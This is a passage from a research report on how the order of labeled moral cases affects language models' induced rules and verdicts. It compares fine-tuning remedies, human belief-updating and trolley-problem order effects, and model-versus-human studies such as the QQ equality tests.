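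In *PERK* (2025), a model stores documents by temporarily updating some of its weights. It processes the documents as an unordered batch, so their positions in the text matter much less. In the same experiment, an ordinarily fine-tuned model's score fell to nearly 0% when the relevant document moved to a position it hadn't occupied in training. PERK requires a round of training for every new set of documents. Because this training changes the weights, learning moral cases this way would not be in-context learning.

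### Fine-tuning

*Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* suggests, as future work, fine-tuning on prompts whose examples appear in random positions. More training on ordinary prompts may not be enough. In Gao and Gao's fine-tuning experiment, the model came to rely about three times as much on the heads that retrieve labels, whether the training prompts were long or short, but the heads that counter recency didn't get stronger.

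Kim and colleagues trained models to reduce drift. Their method adjusts a model's weights so that its prediction for the next answer matches its average prediction a few answers later. This greatly reduced violations of the martingale property and kept accuracy about the same, but it didn't always make the stated probabilities more reliable. The method also targets only drift, and a model with no drift can still depend heavily on order, as the exponential-smoothing learner does.

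Bayesian fine-tuning trains a model to copy the answers of an ideal Bayesian learner instead of the correct answers. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (October 2026) examined models trained in both ways in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*. The models recommended one of three flights to a user with fixed but unknown preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. After each of five rounds, they saw which flight the user preferred. In the last round, Gemma 2 9B agreed with the ideal learner 84% of the time when trained on Bayesian answers and 69% of the time when trained on users' true choices.

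They then shuffled the evidence from the first four rounds. Neither accuracy nor the beliefs about the user's preferences decoded from the models' internal activations changed significantly for either model. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Bayesian training removes order dependence, because the other model was equally unaffected. The untrained model wasn't a useful baseline because its accuracy was close to chance in any order. Individual recommendations could also have changed in opposite directions, leaving accuracy stable.

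Bayesian training changed how the model used its beliefs. Tsvilodub and colleagues altered the encoded preferences and tested whether the recommendations changed or stayed the same as they should. The Bayesian-trained model had a balanced accuracy, which weights the two cases equally, of 77%, compared with 52% for the other model.

Applying the method to morality would require an ideal learner for the model to copy. The flight task has one because the researchers wrote down every possible preference and its prior probability. A trainer could write down the possible rules and their priors for invented norms, such as those about ringing the village bell, and then test whether any gain carries over to familiar norms. For real moral questions, the trainer's choice of rules and priors would shape the ideal learner's verdicts, so a model could become less sensitive to order by becoming more committed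 to the trainer's moral views.

### Why choosing the best order doesn't solve the problem

A common approach in few-shot prompting is to try many orders on a development set (labeled questions kept aside for tuning) and keep the order that scores best. *PLR* (2026) searches for a good order with a Plackett-Luce model, which assigns probabilities to rankings. Choosing an order this way may raise accuracy, but the language model remains as sensitive to order as before. Lu and colleagues also found that a good order for one model may be a bad one for another.

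Part of the apparent improvement from choosing the best order can be luck. Suppose all 24 orders of four cases have a true accuracy of 80%, and the user tests each on 100 questions. If the results were independent, the best order would score about 88% on average. The extra eight points would disappear on new questions.

With moral cases, the development set also lets the chooser influence the verdict. In the earlier made-up battery of 20 questions, the order A, C, B led the model to R2 and the order B, A, C led it to R1. A chooser who thinks emergencies excuse broken promises would label the development questions accordingly and end up with A, C, B, while a stricter chooser would end up with B, A, C. Both could publish the same three cases with the same verdicts, and a reader who saw only one of the prompts could not tell that the order had decided the airport case.

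## How order affects people's beliefs and moral judgments

People's judgments also depend on the order in which they see information. Psychologists have mostly studied this with evidence about facts, and sometimes with moral dilemmas. One experiment comes close to measuring whether order changes the rule a person draws from a set of moral cases, but none of the studies below gave people moral cases with verdicts attached.

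### The belief-adjustment model

The best-known account of order effects in people is the belief-adjustment model, which Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn set out in 1992. A person starts from a current belief, called the anchor, and adjusts it for each new piece of evidence:

$$S_k = S_{k-1} + w_k\,[\,s(x_k) - R\,]$$

Here S_k is the strength of the belief after k items, from 0 to 1, and s(x_k) is the person's evaluation of item k. R is a reference point and w_k is the weight of the adjustment. When people treat each item as counting for or against a hypothesis, R is 0 and the evaluations run from −1 to 1. The weight then depends on the anchor:

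$$w_k = \begin{cases} \alpha\, S_{k-1} & \text{if the item counts against the hypothesis} \\ \beta\,(1 - S_{k-1}) & \text{if it counts in favor} \end{cases}$$

The constants α and β measure how sensitive the person is to each kind of evidence. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) explains that a stronger belief falls further after negative information and rises less after positive information.

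Case B (the trip to hospital, "not wrong") supports the hypothesis that preventing serious harm excuses breaking a promise, and case D (the river rescue, "wrong") counts against it. Suppose a person's belief in the hypothesis starts at 0.5, they evaluate case B at +0.5 and case D at −0.5, and α and β both equal 1.

| Order | Start | After the first case | After the second case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
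| B, then D | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| D, then B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

Case D halves the person's current belief, so it lowers the belief more when B has already raised it. Case B halves the remaining doubt, so it raises the belief more when D has already lowered it. The last case has the larger effect in both orders, which is a recency effect. A Bayesian learner who found the two cases equally strong would return to 0.5 in either order.

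If p is β times the strength of the supporting item and q is α times the strength of the opposing one, the two orders give final beliefs that differ by pq, whatever the starting belief. Stronger conflicting items therefore produce more recency. If both items support the hypothesis, the remaining doubt is (1 − S₀)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which is the same in either order. So the model predicts no order effect when all the evidence points the same way.

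This last prediction changes when people estimate a quantity, such as an average, instead of weighing evidence for and against a hypothesis. R is then the current belief, and each item moves the belief part of the way toward that item's value. With a constant weight, this is the exponential-smoothing learner that passed the martingale test even though its beliefs depended heavily on order.

### Judging after every item or only at the end

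The model's predictions also depend on when people give their judgment. If they answer after every item, they adjust once per item, as in the table. If they answer only at the end, they can use the first item as the anchor and combine the rest into a single adjustment, which gives the first item more influence.

Suppose the person reads two cases like B and two like D, all equally strong. If the person answers after every case, the final belief is 0.22 when the supporting cases come first and 0.78 when they come last, which is a recency effect. If the person answers only at the end, using the first case as the anchor and averaging the other three into one adjustment, the same cases produce a primacy effect. The final belief is then 0.625 when the supporting cases come first and 0.375 when they come last.

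Hogarth and Einhorn made these predictions for mixed evidence:

| Series | Judgment after every item | Judgment only at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short, simple items | Recency | Primacy |
| Short, complex items | Recency | Recency |
| Long | Shift toward primacy | Shift toward primacy |

Complex items are hard to hold in mind together, so people update as they go even when they are asked for an answer only at the end. In a long series, people become less sensitive to each new item, so early items keep more of their influence. A set of six one-sentence moral cases would be a short series of simple items. If people read it as the model assumes, asking for a verdict after every case rather than only at the end could reverse the order effect.

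Experiments have supported the prediction of recency with short, mixed evidence fairly well. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency when items conflicted, whether each person saw one order or several. Recency was stronger when the conflicting items were further apart in value, as the pq formula implies, and it remained after participants were trained in the task. But the prediction doesn't hold for everyone. In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts found that order affected experienced tax professionals but not inexperienced ones, who responded to what the client wanted.

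More recent evidence suggests that the average order effect can misdescribe most people. *The Structure of Sequential Updating* (Sarnoff, 2025) asked participants to judge which of two states was true from four signals, reporting a probability after each one. In the key sequences, three signals agreed and one conflicted. If each signal is right 80% of the time, the Bayesian probability of the state favored by the three signals is 94% after all four, regardless of where the conflicting signal appears. Order affected the answers of only a quarter to a third of participants. Their final probabilities for that state were 25 to 57 percentage points lower when the conflicting signal came last, and many ended up favoring the wrong state. Whether the conflicting signal came second or third made almost no difference. Sarnoff also notes that some earlier studies found recency effects, while others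 found that people stick to their first impression.

Another of Sarnoff's results challenges the idea of anchoring itself. In the basic belief-adjustment equation, the new belief depends only on the current belief and the next item, not on how the person reached the current belief. Sarnoff tested this kind of assumption by comparing two updates by the same participant on the same signal. In one, the participant had reached a probability of, say, 70% by seeing earlier signals. In the other, the experimenter stated 70% as the starting point. Even participants who were unaffected by order gave more extreme answers in the first case, by as much as 15 points. They seem to have kept track of the whole sequence instead of adjusting a single number.

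### Learners that remember only a few hypotheses

Another explanation starts from Bayes' rule and adds a limit on memory. An exact Bayesian learner tracks every hypothesis it considers possible, which quickly becomes impractical. A particle filter, a standard statistical method, keeps only a sample of hypotheses (the "particles") and updates the sample with each new observation. It comes close to Bayes' rule with thousands of particles, but with only a few it can drop a hypothesis before the evidence for it arrives.

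For example, suppose a learner can hold at most two of the three promise-breaking rules at a time. It starts by drawing two rules at random, possibly the same one twice. After each case, it makes two new draws from the rules it holds, favoring those that fit the case better. It reads case B, which strongly supports R2 (breaking a promise is wrong unless it prevents serious harm), and two cases like A, which fit all three rules equally well.

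| Position of case B | Average share of R2 at the end |
| --- | --- |
| First | 0.51 |
| Second | 0.42 |
| Last | 0.38 |
| Bayesian learner, any position | 0.82 |

This is a primacy effect. The redraws after the neutral cases discard rules by chance, so when case B comes late, more learners have already lost R2 and can't recover it.

A different limit on memory produces recency. A learner might hold one rule, keep it until a case contradicts it, and then pick any rule that fits that case. After B and then D, it would hold R1 or R3, and after D and then B, it would hold R2. So knowing that a learner has a poor memory isn't enough to predict whether it will favor early or late cases.

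In 2010, Adam Sanborn, Thomas Griffiths and Danielle Navarro used particle filters to model how people learn categories. Each particle is one way of sorting the items seen so far into groups. A learner with a single particle assigns each new item to a group and never changes that assignment, so early items shape the groups that later ones join. The researchers found that the single-particle model described people's answers well in several existing experiments, none of them about morality.

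This kind of forgetting may not explain order effects in language models, because a transformer can still attend to every labeled case when it processes the query.

### Which trolley judgments move

Most research on order and moral judgment uses the trolley problem. In the Switch version, a runaway train will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the Push version, the only way to stop the train is to push a person in front of it. Most people accept diverting the train but reject pushing the person.

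Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, tested five versions of the trolley problem on 50 people at the University of Göttingen. In each version, one death would save three people. Half the participants started with Push and moved gradually toward Switch, and the other half saw the reverse order. They rated whether the person in the story should act, from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("absolutely"). A separate group of 100 students rated one version each, which shows how people judge each case by itself.

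| Action | By itself | Sequence starting with Switch | Sequence starting with Push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push a person off a bridge | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Drop a person through a trap door | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 |
| Redirect a train with a person inside | 4.15 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Redirect an empty train over a person | 4.40 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Switch the runaway train to a side track | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |

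The rating for Push was the same in both sequences, but the rating for Switch was 1.4 points lower when it came last. This is a large effect, about 0.95 standard deviations, and it reversed the majority verdict. When Switch came first, 17 of 25 participants agreed with diverting the train, and when it came last, 17 of 25 disagreed.

Disapproval carried over from case to case much more than approval did. Seventeen of the 20 participants who began by rejecting Push still rejected Switch at the end, but only six of the 17 who began by accepting Switch accepted Push at the end. Wiegmann and colleagues point to a similar pattern in an earlier experiment that used only Switch and Push, where 94% of people accepted diverting the train when they judged it first and 78% when they judged it after Push. Acceptance of pushing stayed just under 50%. They suspect that their own effect was larger because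 each case differed only slightly from the one before, but they didn't test this by varying the similarity.

One possible cause is that Push upsets people and leaves them in a disapproving mood. Wiegmann and Okan (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgment*, tested this by having some participants read about incest or a starved child before judging Switch. The stories had no effect, whereas judging Push first lowered the average rating of Switch from 4.02 to 3.28. In another experiment, judging Push first lowered the rating of Switch when the push saved three people but had no significant effect when it saved nobody, even though the push still killed an innocent person.

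An earlier case seems to affect judgments of a later one only if both trade one life for others. A mood, or a general reminder that killing is wrong, doesn't seem to be enough. This fits the idea that people carry over a judgment about a type of case, but Wiegmann and Okan didn't find the mechanism. When they asked participants to justify their verdict on Switch, or first showed them a case meant to bring to mind the principle of saving the greater number, later judgments didn't change.

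### When the order of cases changes a principle

To find a human parallel to a rule induced from examples, an experimenter has to ask people about something more general than the next case. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) did this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* with professional philosophers, other academics and people without advanced degrees. Participants judged pairs of scenarios in different orders and then said whether they endorsed related moral principles.

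All three groups showed order effects of similar size on the scenarios. Among philosophers, 54% rated Switch and Push as morally equivalent when Switch came first, compared with 73% when Push came first. For the 91 participants with a philosophy doctorate and a background in ethics, the figures were 50% and 75%.

One of the principles was the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect of pursuing it. The doctrine can justify treating Push as worse than Switch, because the person's death is the means of stopping the train in Push and a side effect in Switch. Participants read a description of the two kinds of killing and said whether the first was morally better, worse or the same. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports how many philosophers answered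 "worse":

| Group and comparison | Order that encourages a distinction | Order that discourages it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All philosophers, order of Switch and Push | 62% | 46% |
| All philosophers, order of two pairs of scenarios | 70% | 28% |
| Ethics specialists, order of two pairs | 62% | 29% |

The second pair of scenarios concerned moral luck, where the same conduct, such as drunk driving, either does no harm or kills someone. The odds that a philosopher endorsed the doctrine were six times as high when both pairs came in the order that encouraged people to draw distinctions as when both came in the opposite order. The philosophers had all seen every scenario before they judged the doctrine, just as a model in a shuffling test can see every case before it states the rule.

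Schwitzgebel concludes that order influenced some of the philosophers' judgments of the scenarios, and that they then chose a principle that justified those judgments, rather than judging by a stable principle. Non-philosophers' views on the doctrine didn't follow this pattern, perhaps because many of them didn't connect an abstract question with stories they had read much earlier.

In the same experiment, order also affected philosophers' views on a principle about moral luck, but not on one about the difference between acting and failing to act. For non-philosophers, order affected views on the second principle but not the first. The order of the moral luck cases also affected philosophers' views on Double Effect, which the researchers hadn't predicted.

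### The attempt to repeat the finding

*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) tested 497 philosophers and 921 people with graduate degrees in other fields. Participants rated the trolley cases Switch and either Push or Drop (a version of Push with a trap door) from 1 ("extremely morally good") to 7 ("extremely morally bad").

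| Scenario | Mean rating when first | Mean rating when second | Difference in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

Ratings of Switch again changed most, but people also rated Push slightly more acceptable after Switch. The Göttingen experiment had only 25 people per order, so it would have had about a one-in-ten chance of detecting a shift as small as the one for Push. Order may therefore have a small effect on judgments of Push.

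The researchers asked half the participants to reflect, to consider other ways of describing each case, and to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. This roughly doubled response times but didn't reduce the order effects. The effects also weren't detectably smaller for philosophers who said they knew the cases, claimed expertise on them, or reported already having a stable opinion.

However, the effect on the principle did not reappear. Among philosophers, 59% endorsed Double Effect when Switch came first and 62% did when it came second, a 3-point difference in the direction opposite to the prediction. The 95% interval ran from 12 points in that opposite direction to 6 points in the predicted one, which excludes the 16-point effect from 2012. Non-philosophers also differed in the opposite direction, with 51% endorsing the principle when Switch came first and 58% when it came second.

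Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that the second experiment left out the first one's moral luck cases and its cases about acting and failing to act, and added unrelated choices between risky and safe programs before the question about the principle. Only 66 philosophers both saw Push without instructions to reflect and were unfamiliar with earlier research of this kind, the conditions closest to the first experiment. Their results were too imprecise to confirm or rule out a 16-point effect.

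The order effect on individual verdicts therefore has strong support, but the evidence for an effect on principles comes mainly from the 2012 experiment. The second experiment showed that the content of the cases can influence a principle. Philosophers who had seen Push were less likely than those who had seen Drop to say that harming someone face to face is better than harming them impersonally (22% compared with 32%). This is not an order effect, because the two groups read different cases.

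### Were participants learning from the first case?

Rini argues in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* that philosophers already know these cases and have probably discussed them many times, so we would expect them to repeat their usual answers whatever the order. Those who didn't may never have settled on an answer, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about the considered judgments on which philosophers build theories. Rini also notes that the largest shift in support for Double Effect involved only 42% of philosophers and 34% of ethicists.

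The 2015 experiment was partly a response to this criticism, and its results suggest that familiarity and self-reported stability offer little protection against order effects. Self-reports may also be unreliable, since professionals may be reluctant to describe their views as unstable. The 42% figure is a minimum because it is the difference between the endorsement rates under two orders. If some philosophers would have shifted in the opposite direction, more than 42% were sensitive to order.

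Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, question whether most of these results show a mistake. They distinguish two kinds of order effect. In a genuine ordering effect, people answer after seeing all the material, and their answers still depend on its order. In an updating effect, people answer after each case, so those who see a case second know something that those who see it first do not. A changed answer may reflect learning, so an updating effect is not by itself a reason to call a judgment unreliable.

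The same distinction applies to the three-rule learner, whose beliefs have to agree across orders only once it has read every case. By this standard, the changes in ratings of Switch are updating effects, because people who rated it first hadn't yet read Push. The effect on Double Effect, which failed to replicate, is an ordering effect, because people answered that question after all the scenarios.

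A moral case can teach people something even without a verdict. In an experiment that Horne and Livengood discuss, a dilemma about killing a healthy person to provide organs for transplant changed how strongly people agreed with a moral belief they had rated earlier. The researchers hid the dilemma among unrelated ones so that participants would be less likely to adjust their ratings just to look consistent. Someone who reads Push before Switch might similarly notice, for the first time, that both involve killing a bystander.

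Schwitzgebel has replied that this is plausible for newcomers but not for experts, who are unlikely to learn anything from a short description of a case they have taught for years. Horne and Livengood also argue that because perception and memory depend on order, rejecting every order-dependent judgment would lead to skepticism about almost everything. Schwitzgebel accepts this and says that what matters is how large and common the effects are. In his experiments with Cushman, order typically shifted opinion by 10 to 20 percentage points.

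### Verdicts people give and verdicts a prompt supplies

Participants in the trolley studies supplied their own verdicts, which changed with the order of the cases, whereas in a few-shot prompt each case keeps the same verdict wherever it appears. This difference matters for the induced rule.

Suppose one person sees Switch first and judges Switch acceptable and Push wrong, while another sees Push first and judges both wrong. A Bayesian learner then uses each person's verdicts as a separate set of labeled cases to infer whether killing one person to save several is always wrong or wrong only when the death is the means. If the two principles start out equally probable and each verdict has a 90% chance of following the true one, the learner gives the "only as a means" principle a probability of 0.9 based on the first person's verdicts and 0.1 based on the second person's.

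The order of the evidence doesn't affect this learner, but it reaches opposite conclusions because the verdicts differ. The shift in philosophers' support for Double Effect could have arisen in the same way, if order changed their verdicts and they then learned coherently from them. So even if the 2012 result is real, it doesn't show that people infer different rules from the same labeled cases.

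To test that, an experimenter would have to give people both the cases and the verdicts, vary only the order, and then ask about new cases. No published study seems to have done this with a moral norm. Experiments on category learning, including those that compare blocked and mixed sequences, come closest because the experimenter tells people which category each item belongs to. But people already have beliefs about promises and killing, and learning a category of shapes or lines draws on few of them.

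The village bell norm would suit such a study because participants would have no prior opinion about it. They could read the same statement about shuffling as a model would. Each person could see the cases in only one order, because people can't unlearn them before seeing them in another. The study would need about 150 people per order to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 62% versus 46%.

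## Comparing language models with people on moral cases

Nobody seems to have shuffled labeled moral cases in a prompt and compared the model's judgments with those of people who read the same cases in the same orders. *Think Before You Lie*, the March 2026 paper on honesty, lists sequences of dilemmas as untested.

Four other studies come close. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) asked two models questions that people had already answered in the same orders. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) checked a model against a regularity found in opinion polls. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) reversed the answer options under moral dilemmas. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated the effect of an option's position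 from the effect of its wording.

| Study | Material | What changed order | Comparison with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vitali and Banaji | Judgments about gender and occupation | Questions, and the man and woman in a comparison | Same tasks and orders |
| Kang | Mostly opinion-poll questions | Questions | Published poll results only |
| De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues | Moral dilemmas | Answer options | None for order |
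| Huang | Moral dilemmas | Answer options | Human choices as background only |

### The same questions for people and models

In 2019, Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji found that people use gender base rates when they estimate who is likely to be a doctor or pilot, but condemn someone else for doing the same. Vitali and Banaji repeated the experiments with GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025 version). Both models are now several generations old, so current ones may behave differently.

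In the main experiment, a man and a woman work for an airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. Respondents estimated the chance that the man was the pilot, learned that one of the two had spoken to air traffic control, and then estimated again. They also estimated how often pilots and flight attendants speak to air traffic control, either before or after the other two questions. The experiment included 348 people and 840 separate conversations with each model. A similar experiment about a doctor and a nurse included 294 people and 420 conversations with each model.

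The table shows the mean final estimate for the doctor task and the median for the pilot task. The last column gives the study's reported effect size, the rank-biserial correlation. If one answer is drawn at random from each order, this is the absolute difference between the chance that the first answer is higher and the chance that it is lower.

| Task and respondent | Frequency questions first | Frequency questions last | Effect size |
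| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor, people | 77% | 87% | 0.33 |
| Doctor, GPT-4o | 94% | 97% | 0.54 |
| Doctor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 97% | 0.74 |
| Pilot, people | 90% | 90% | 0.01 |
| Pilot, GPT-4o | 100% | 95% | 0.99 |
| Pilot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 95% | 0.89 |

In the pilot task, order changed both models' answers but had no detectable effect on people's. In the doctor task, people's average moved by ten percentage points, more than either model's. People still had the smallest effect size, because the models' answers vary so little that a shift of a few points separates the two orders almost completely. Claude's average moved in the opposite direction from people's on this estimate. On the first estimate in the doctor task, it moved in the same direction as people's, but by 21 points compared with 5.

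These shifts may not be mistakes. Respondents who got the frequency questions last gave their final estimate before thinking about them, so the two groups had not considered the same material when they answered. In the terms introduced for the trolley studies, this is an updating effect, not a genuine ordering effect.

The study's moral ratings are more relevant to this report's moral cases, because respondents gave them after reading everything. Respondents rated a "Person X", who had said a man was more likely than a woman to hold some job although both had done the same work. They scored the statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. In one experiment the job was butcher, firefighter or construction worker, and either the man or the woman came first. For a typical profession, the average rating differed between the two orders by about 0.95 points for GPT-4o,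 0.65 for Claude and 0.21 for people (calculated from the published variances). The difference for people is close to the 0.23 or so that chance alone would produce among the 604 of them, so the models were more sensitive to order here.

In the first experiment, swapping the man and woman in the doctor question had no detectable effect on ratings from people or models. Claude gave the lowest possible rating on all four scales in 99.5% of conversations, which left almost no room for its ratings to differ between orders. In the later pilot, which ended with the same doctor question, GPT-4o's median rating was 2.25 with the man first and 2.00 with the woman first. But Person X's claim also changed, from "the man is more likely" to "the woman is less likely", so either the order or the wording could have caused the difference.

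### Separating position from wording

Huang varied question wording and answer order independently to separate their effects on the models' answers. Huang tested ten models, in 23 configurations, on 20 established moral dilemmas about subjects such as assisted dying and sacrificing one person to save others. Some prompts asked whether the model approved of an action and others whether it opposed the action. Each question appeared with "yes" printed first and with "no" printed first.

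A model with a settled view should say "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. For each printed order, let d be the probability that the model supports the action when "yes" means support, minus that probability when "no" means support. A consistent model has a d of 0, and one that answers "no" to everything has a d of −1. The effects of the word and its position are then

$$\text{word} = \frac{d_{\text{yes first}} + d_{\text{no first}}}{2}, \qquad \text{position} = \frac{d_{\text{yes first}} - d_{\text{no first}}}{2}$$

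For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, d was −0.91 with "yes" first. Huang splits this into −0.70 for the word and −0.21 for position, which implies a d of −0.49 with "no" first. The model tended to choose "no" and, less strongly, whichever option came last. An experiment that only reversed the options would have detected the position effect but not the larger word effect.

Even this design can't separate the effect of the word "yes" from the effect of agreeing. Huang therefore replaced the words with neutral labels such as A and B and varied which label stood for which verdict. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had looked nearly unbiased in the yes-no test, with a d of −0.08, but with neutral labels it favored the affirmative verdict by 0.42, whether that meant approving or opposing. The same preference appeared with every other set of labels in the fully crossed tests.

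Labeled moral cases raise the same difficulty. If the last case is labeled "wrong" and the model then answers "wrong", it may be repeating the word, agreeing with a negative judgment or applying a rule. Researchers could help separate these explanations by asking "Is this wrong?" in some prompts and "Is this acceptable?" in others, using the same set of case orders for both questions.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues asked whether training can make a model less sensitive to the order of options. Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, wrote arguments about dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and then compared its arguments in pairs. Training rewarded the winning arguments. On 680 ambiguous dilemmas from another collection, reversing the options changed 14.3% of the original model's verdicts and 6.6% of the trained model's.

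Part of both figures may be noise, because the models answered with some randomness. If a model had a 92% chance of giving its usual verdict on every dilemma, two answers would differ about 15% of the time even with no order effect. If training raised that chance to 97%, the rate would fall to about 6%. Training could therefore have made the model's answers more consistent without changing how it treats the first option. Repeating each prompt in the same order would show how much of each figure is noise.

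The trained model's judgment didn't improve in other ways. It accepted a user's framing of a problem slightly more often, and its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Its stability in one task didn't carry over to comparing other people's arguments, where reversing their order changed its preference in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

Adding four worked examples to the original model's prompt further reduced the share of changed verdicts, to 2.1% with selected examples and 4.3% with random ones. Of the four studies, this one comes closest to testing how models learn from labeled moral cases, but it reversed the options, not the examples.

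### The QQ equality and its record in surveys

Question order can change people's answers while leaving another quantity almost unchanged. In September 1997, Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. It asked half of them about Clinton first and the other half about Gore first.

| | Clinton first | Gore first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinton is honest | 50% | 57% |
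| Gore is honest | 60% | 68% |
| Different answers about the two men | 22.1% | 22.5% |

Opinions of each man moved by seven or eight points, but the share of people who gave the two men different answers hardly changed. The QQ equality (short for "quantum question") states that this share should be the same in both orders. For questions A and B:

$$P_{AB}(\text{yes, no}) + P_{AB}(\text{no, yes}) = P_{BA}(\text{yes, no}) + P_{BA}(\text{no, yes})$$

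The left side is the probability that the two questions get different answers when A comes first, and the right side is the same probability when B comes first. Kang reports that in 2014 Wang, Solloway and colleagues found that the equality held closely in 72 datasets, mostly national surveys. The equality comes from a model that uses the mathematics of quantum measurement, in which answering one question changes a person's state of mind before they answer the next. It has no adjustable parameters, which makes its success in surveys more impressive.

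The QQ equality is a weaker requirement than exchangeability. The earlier check on two generated verdicts required each combination, such as "wrong" for the river case and "not wrong" for the airport case, to have the same probability in either order. The QQ equality requires only that the total probability of the two answers differing be the same in either order, so it can hold even when order effects are large.

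Quantum mathematics isn't the only way to satisfy the QQ equality. Suppose 80% of people accept Switch when they judge it first, and 30% accept Push when they judge it first. One person in five repeats their first answer on the second case, and the others judge each case afresh. Acceptance of Push then rises to 40% after Switch, and acceptance of Switch falls to 70% after Push. In either order, 49.6% of people answer the two cases differently, so the equality holds. This kind of repetition also makes the order effect on each question proportional to the difference between the two questions' acceptance rates when each is asked first. The human surveys showed almost no such relation (the correlation was 0.04), so this simple account doesn't explain people's answers.

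The equality may also fail for people when the questions are moral dilemmas. In the Göttingen trolley experiment, 3 of 25 participants (12%) gave Push and Switch different verdicts when Push came first, and at least 11 of 25 (44%) did when Switch came first. Kang shows that a gap of this kind arises if people repeat one answer more readily than the other:

$$P_{AB}(\text{different}) - P_{BA}(\text{different}) = (r_{\text{no}} - r_{\text{yes}})(p_A - p_B)$$

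Here r is the chance of repeating a "no" or a "yes", and p is the share of people who say "yes" to a question when it comes first. If A is Switch and B is Push, more people accept A than B, so a stronger tendency to repeat disapproval produces more disagreement when Switch comes first. The Göttingen sample was small, and participants judged three other cases between Push and Switch, whereas the equality applies to two questions in a row. Still, a model that violated the equality on moral dilemmas might resemble people more closely than one that satisfied it.

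### Why saturated answers make the equality hard to test

Kang tested the equality on one small model, Qwen3-4B, with 18 pairs of questions. Most came from real surveys, and five were new, including a pair about whether to interview each of two job candidates. The model's probabilities for the two permitted answers gave the distribution for the first question. Kang then placed each answer in the conversation in turn, asked the second question, and combined the probabilities. Kang did this for both question orders and, for the 13 pairs with answers labeled A and B, both ways of assigning the labels.

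Thirteen of the 18 pairs violated the equality by more than 0.02. But 17 were saturated, meaning the model gave one answer a probability above 99% at more than half of the points where Kang recorded the probabilities. Seven of eight pairs remained saturated when the model was asked to answer as an average American in the year of the survey.

A saturated model can satisfy or violate the equality for uninteresting reasons. If it always answers "no", its two answers never differ and the equality holds. If changing the order flips one answer from a near-certain "yes" to a near-certain "no", or the reverse, the two sides of the equality can differ by as much as 1. For one pair of questions, the model answered "no" to both every time in one order and "yes" to both 39% of the time in the other. It satisfied the equality despite this large order effect because its two answers always matched.

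The choice of labels also affected the results. For the Clinton and Gore questions, the difference between the two sides was −0.56 with the labels A and B assigned one way and 0.92 with them swapped. The average, 0.18, is far from both. Swapping the labels changed four of the 13 pairs from a violation to a pass or the reverse. Kang therefore recommends checking how spread out the answers are before interpreting the equality. The same check would matter for any comparison between a model's answers on moral cases and the percentages of people who give each verdict.

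### Designing a fair comparison

A comparison of people and models on labeled cases should start with cases that are new to both. Many people know the trolley problem, and most models' training data includes it and may also cover its order effects. The village bell norm avoids this problem. Both groups should see the same cases, verdicts, shuffle statement and query.

Memory is harder to equalize, because a model can use every case in its prompt when it answers, while a person who reads the cases one at a time may have forgotten the first. An experimenter could leave all the cases on the screen for half the participants and, for the rest, hide each case once they have read it. If people showed an order effect only when the cases were hidden, a similar effect in a model would need an explanation other than forgetting.

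People and models should also answer in the same format. A person's rating on a seven-point scale isn't comparable to a model's probability for the word "wrong", and Huang's results show how much the permitted answers can distort a model's verdict. Both groups could state a decision in their own words, and a judge who doesn't know the order of the cases could classify it. In Huang's experiment, judge models from two families agreed on 99.3% of such classifications, and the resulting positions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the models' ratings of the same dilemmas. Each respondent should answer only at the end, because judging after every case can change the order effect in people and may do so in models.

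#### People and repeated runs

When 60% of people call an act wrong, most of them may hold firm views on one side or the other, whereas a model that calls it wrong in 60% of runs may be close to a coin toss in each run. An experimenter can distinguish these cases by asking each respondent about two acts that fall under the same rule. People who have adopted a rule will usually give matching verdicts. A model that draws each verdict independently, with a 60% chance of "wrong" for each act, will give matching verdicts only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

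More runs make the estimate for one prompt more precise, but they don't show whether the effect appears with other cases. Vitali and Banaji's significance tests treat each conversation as a separate person, so they mainly show that the result would recur with the same prompt. Huang made 1.35 million requests but calculated uncertainty from the variation across at most 18 dilemmas. For labeled cases, it likewise makes sense to calculate uncertainty from the variation across sets of cases. Prompting with different personas or combining several models might produce variation more like that between people, but Kang's persona prompt hardly helped.

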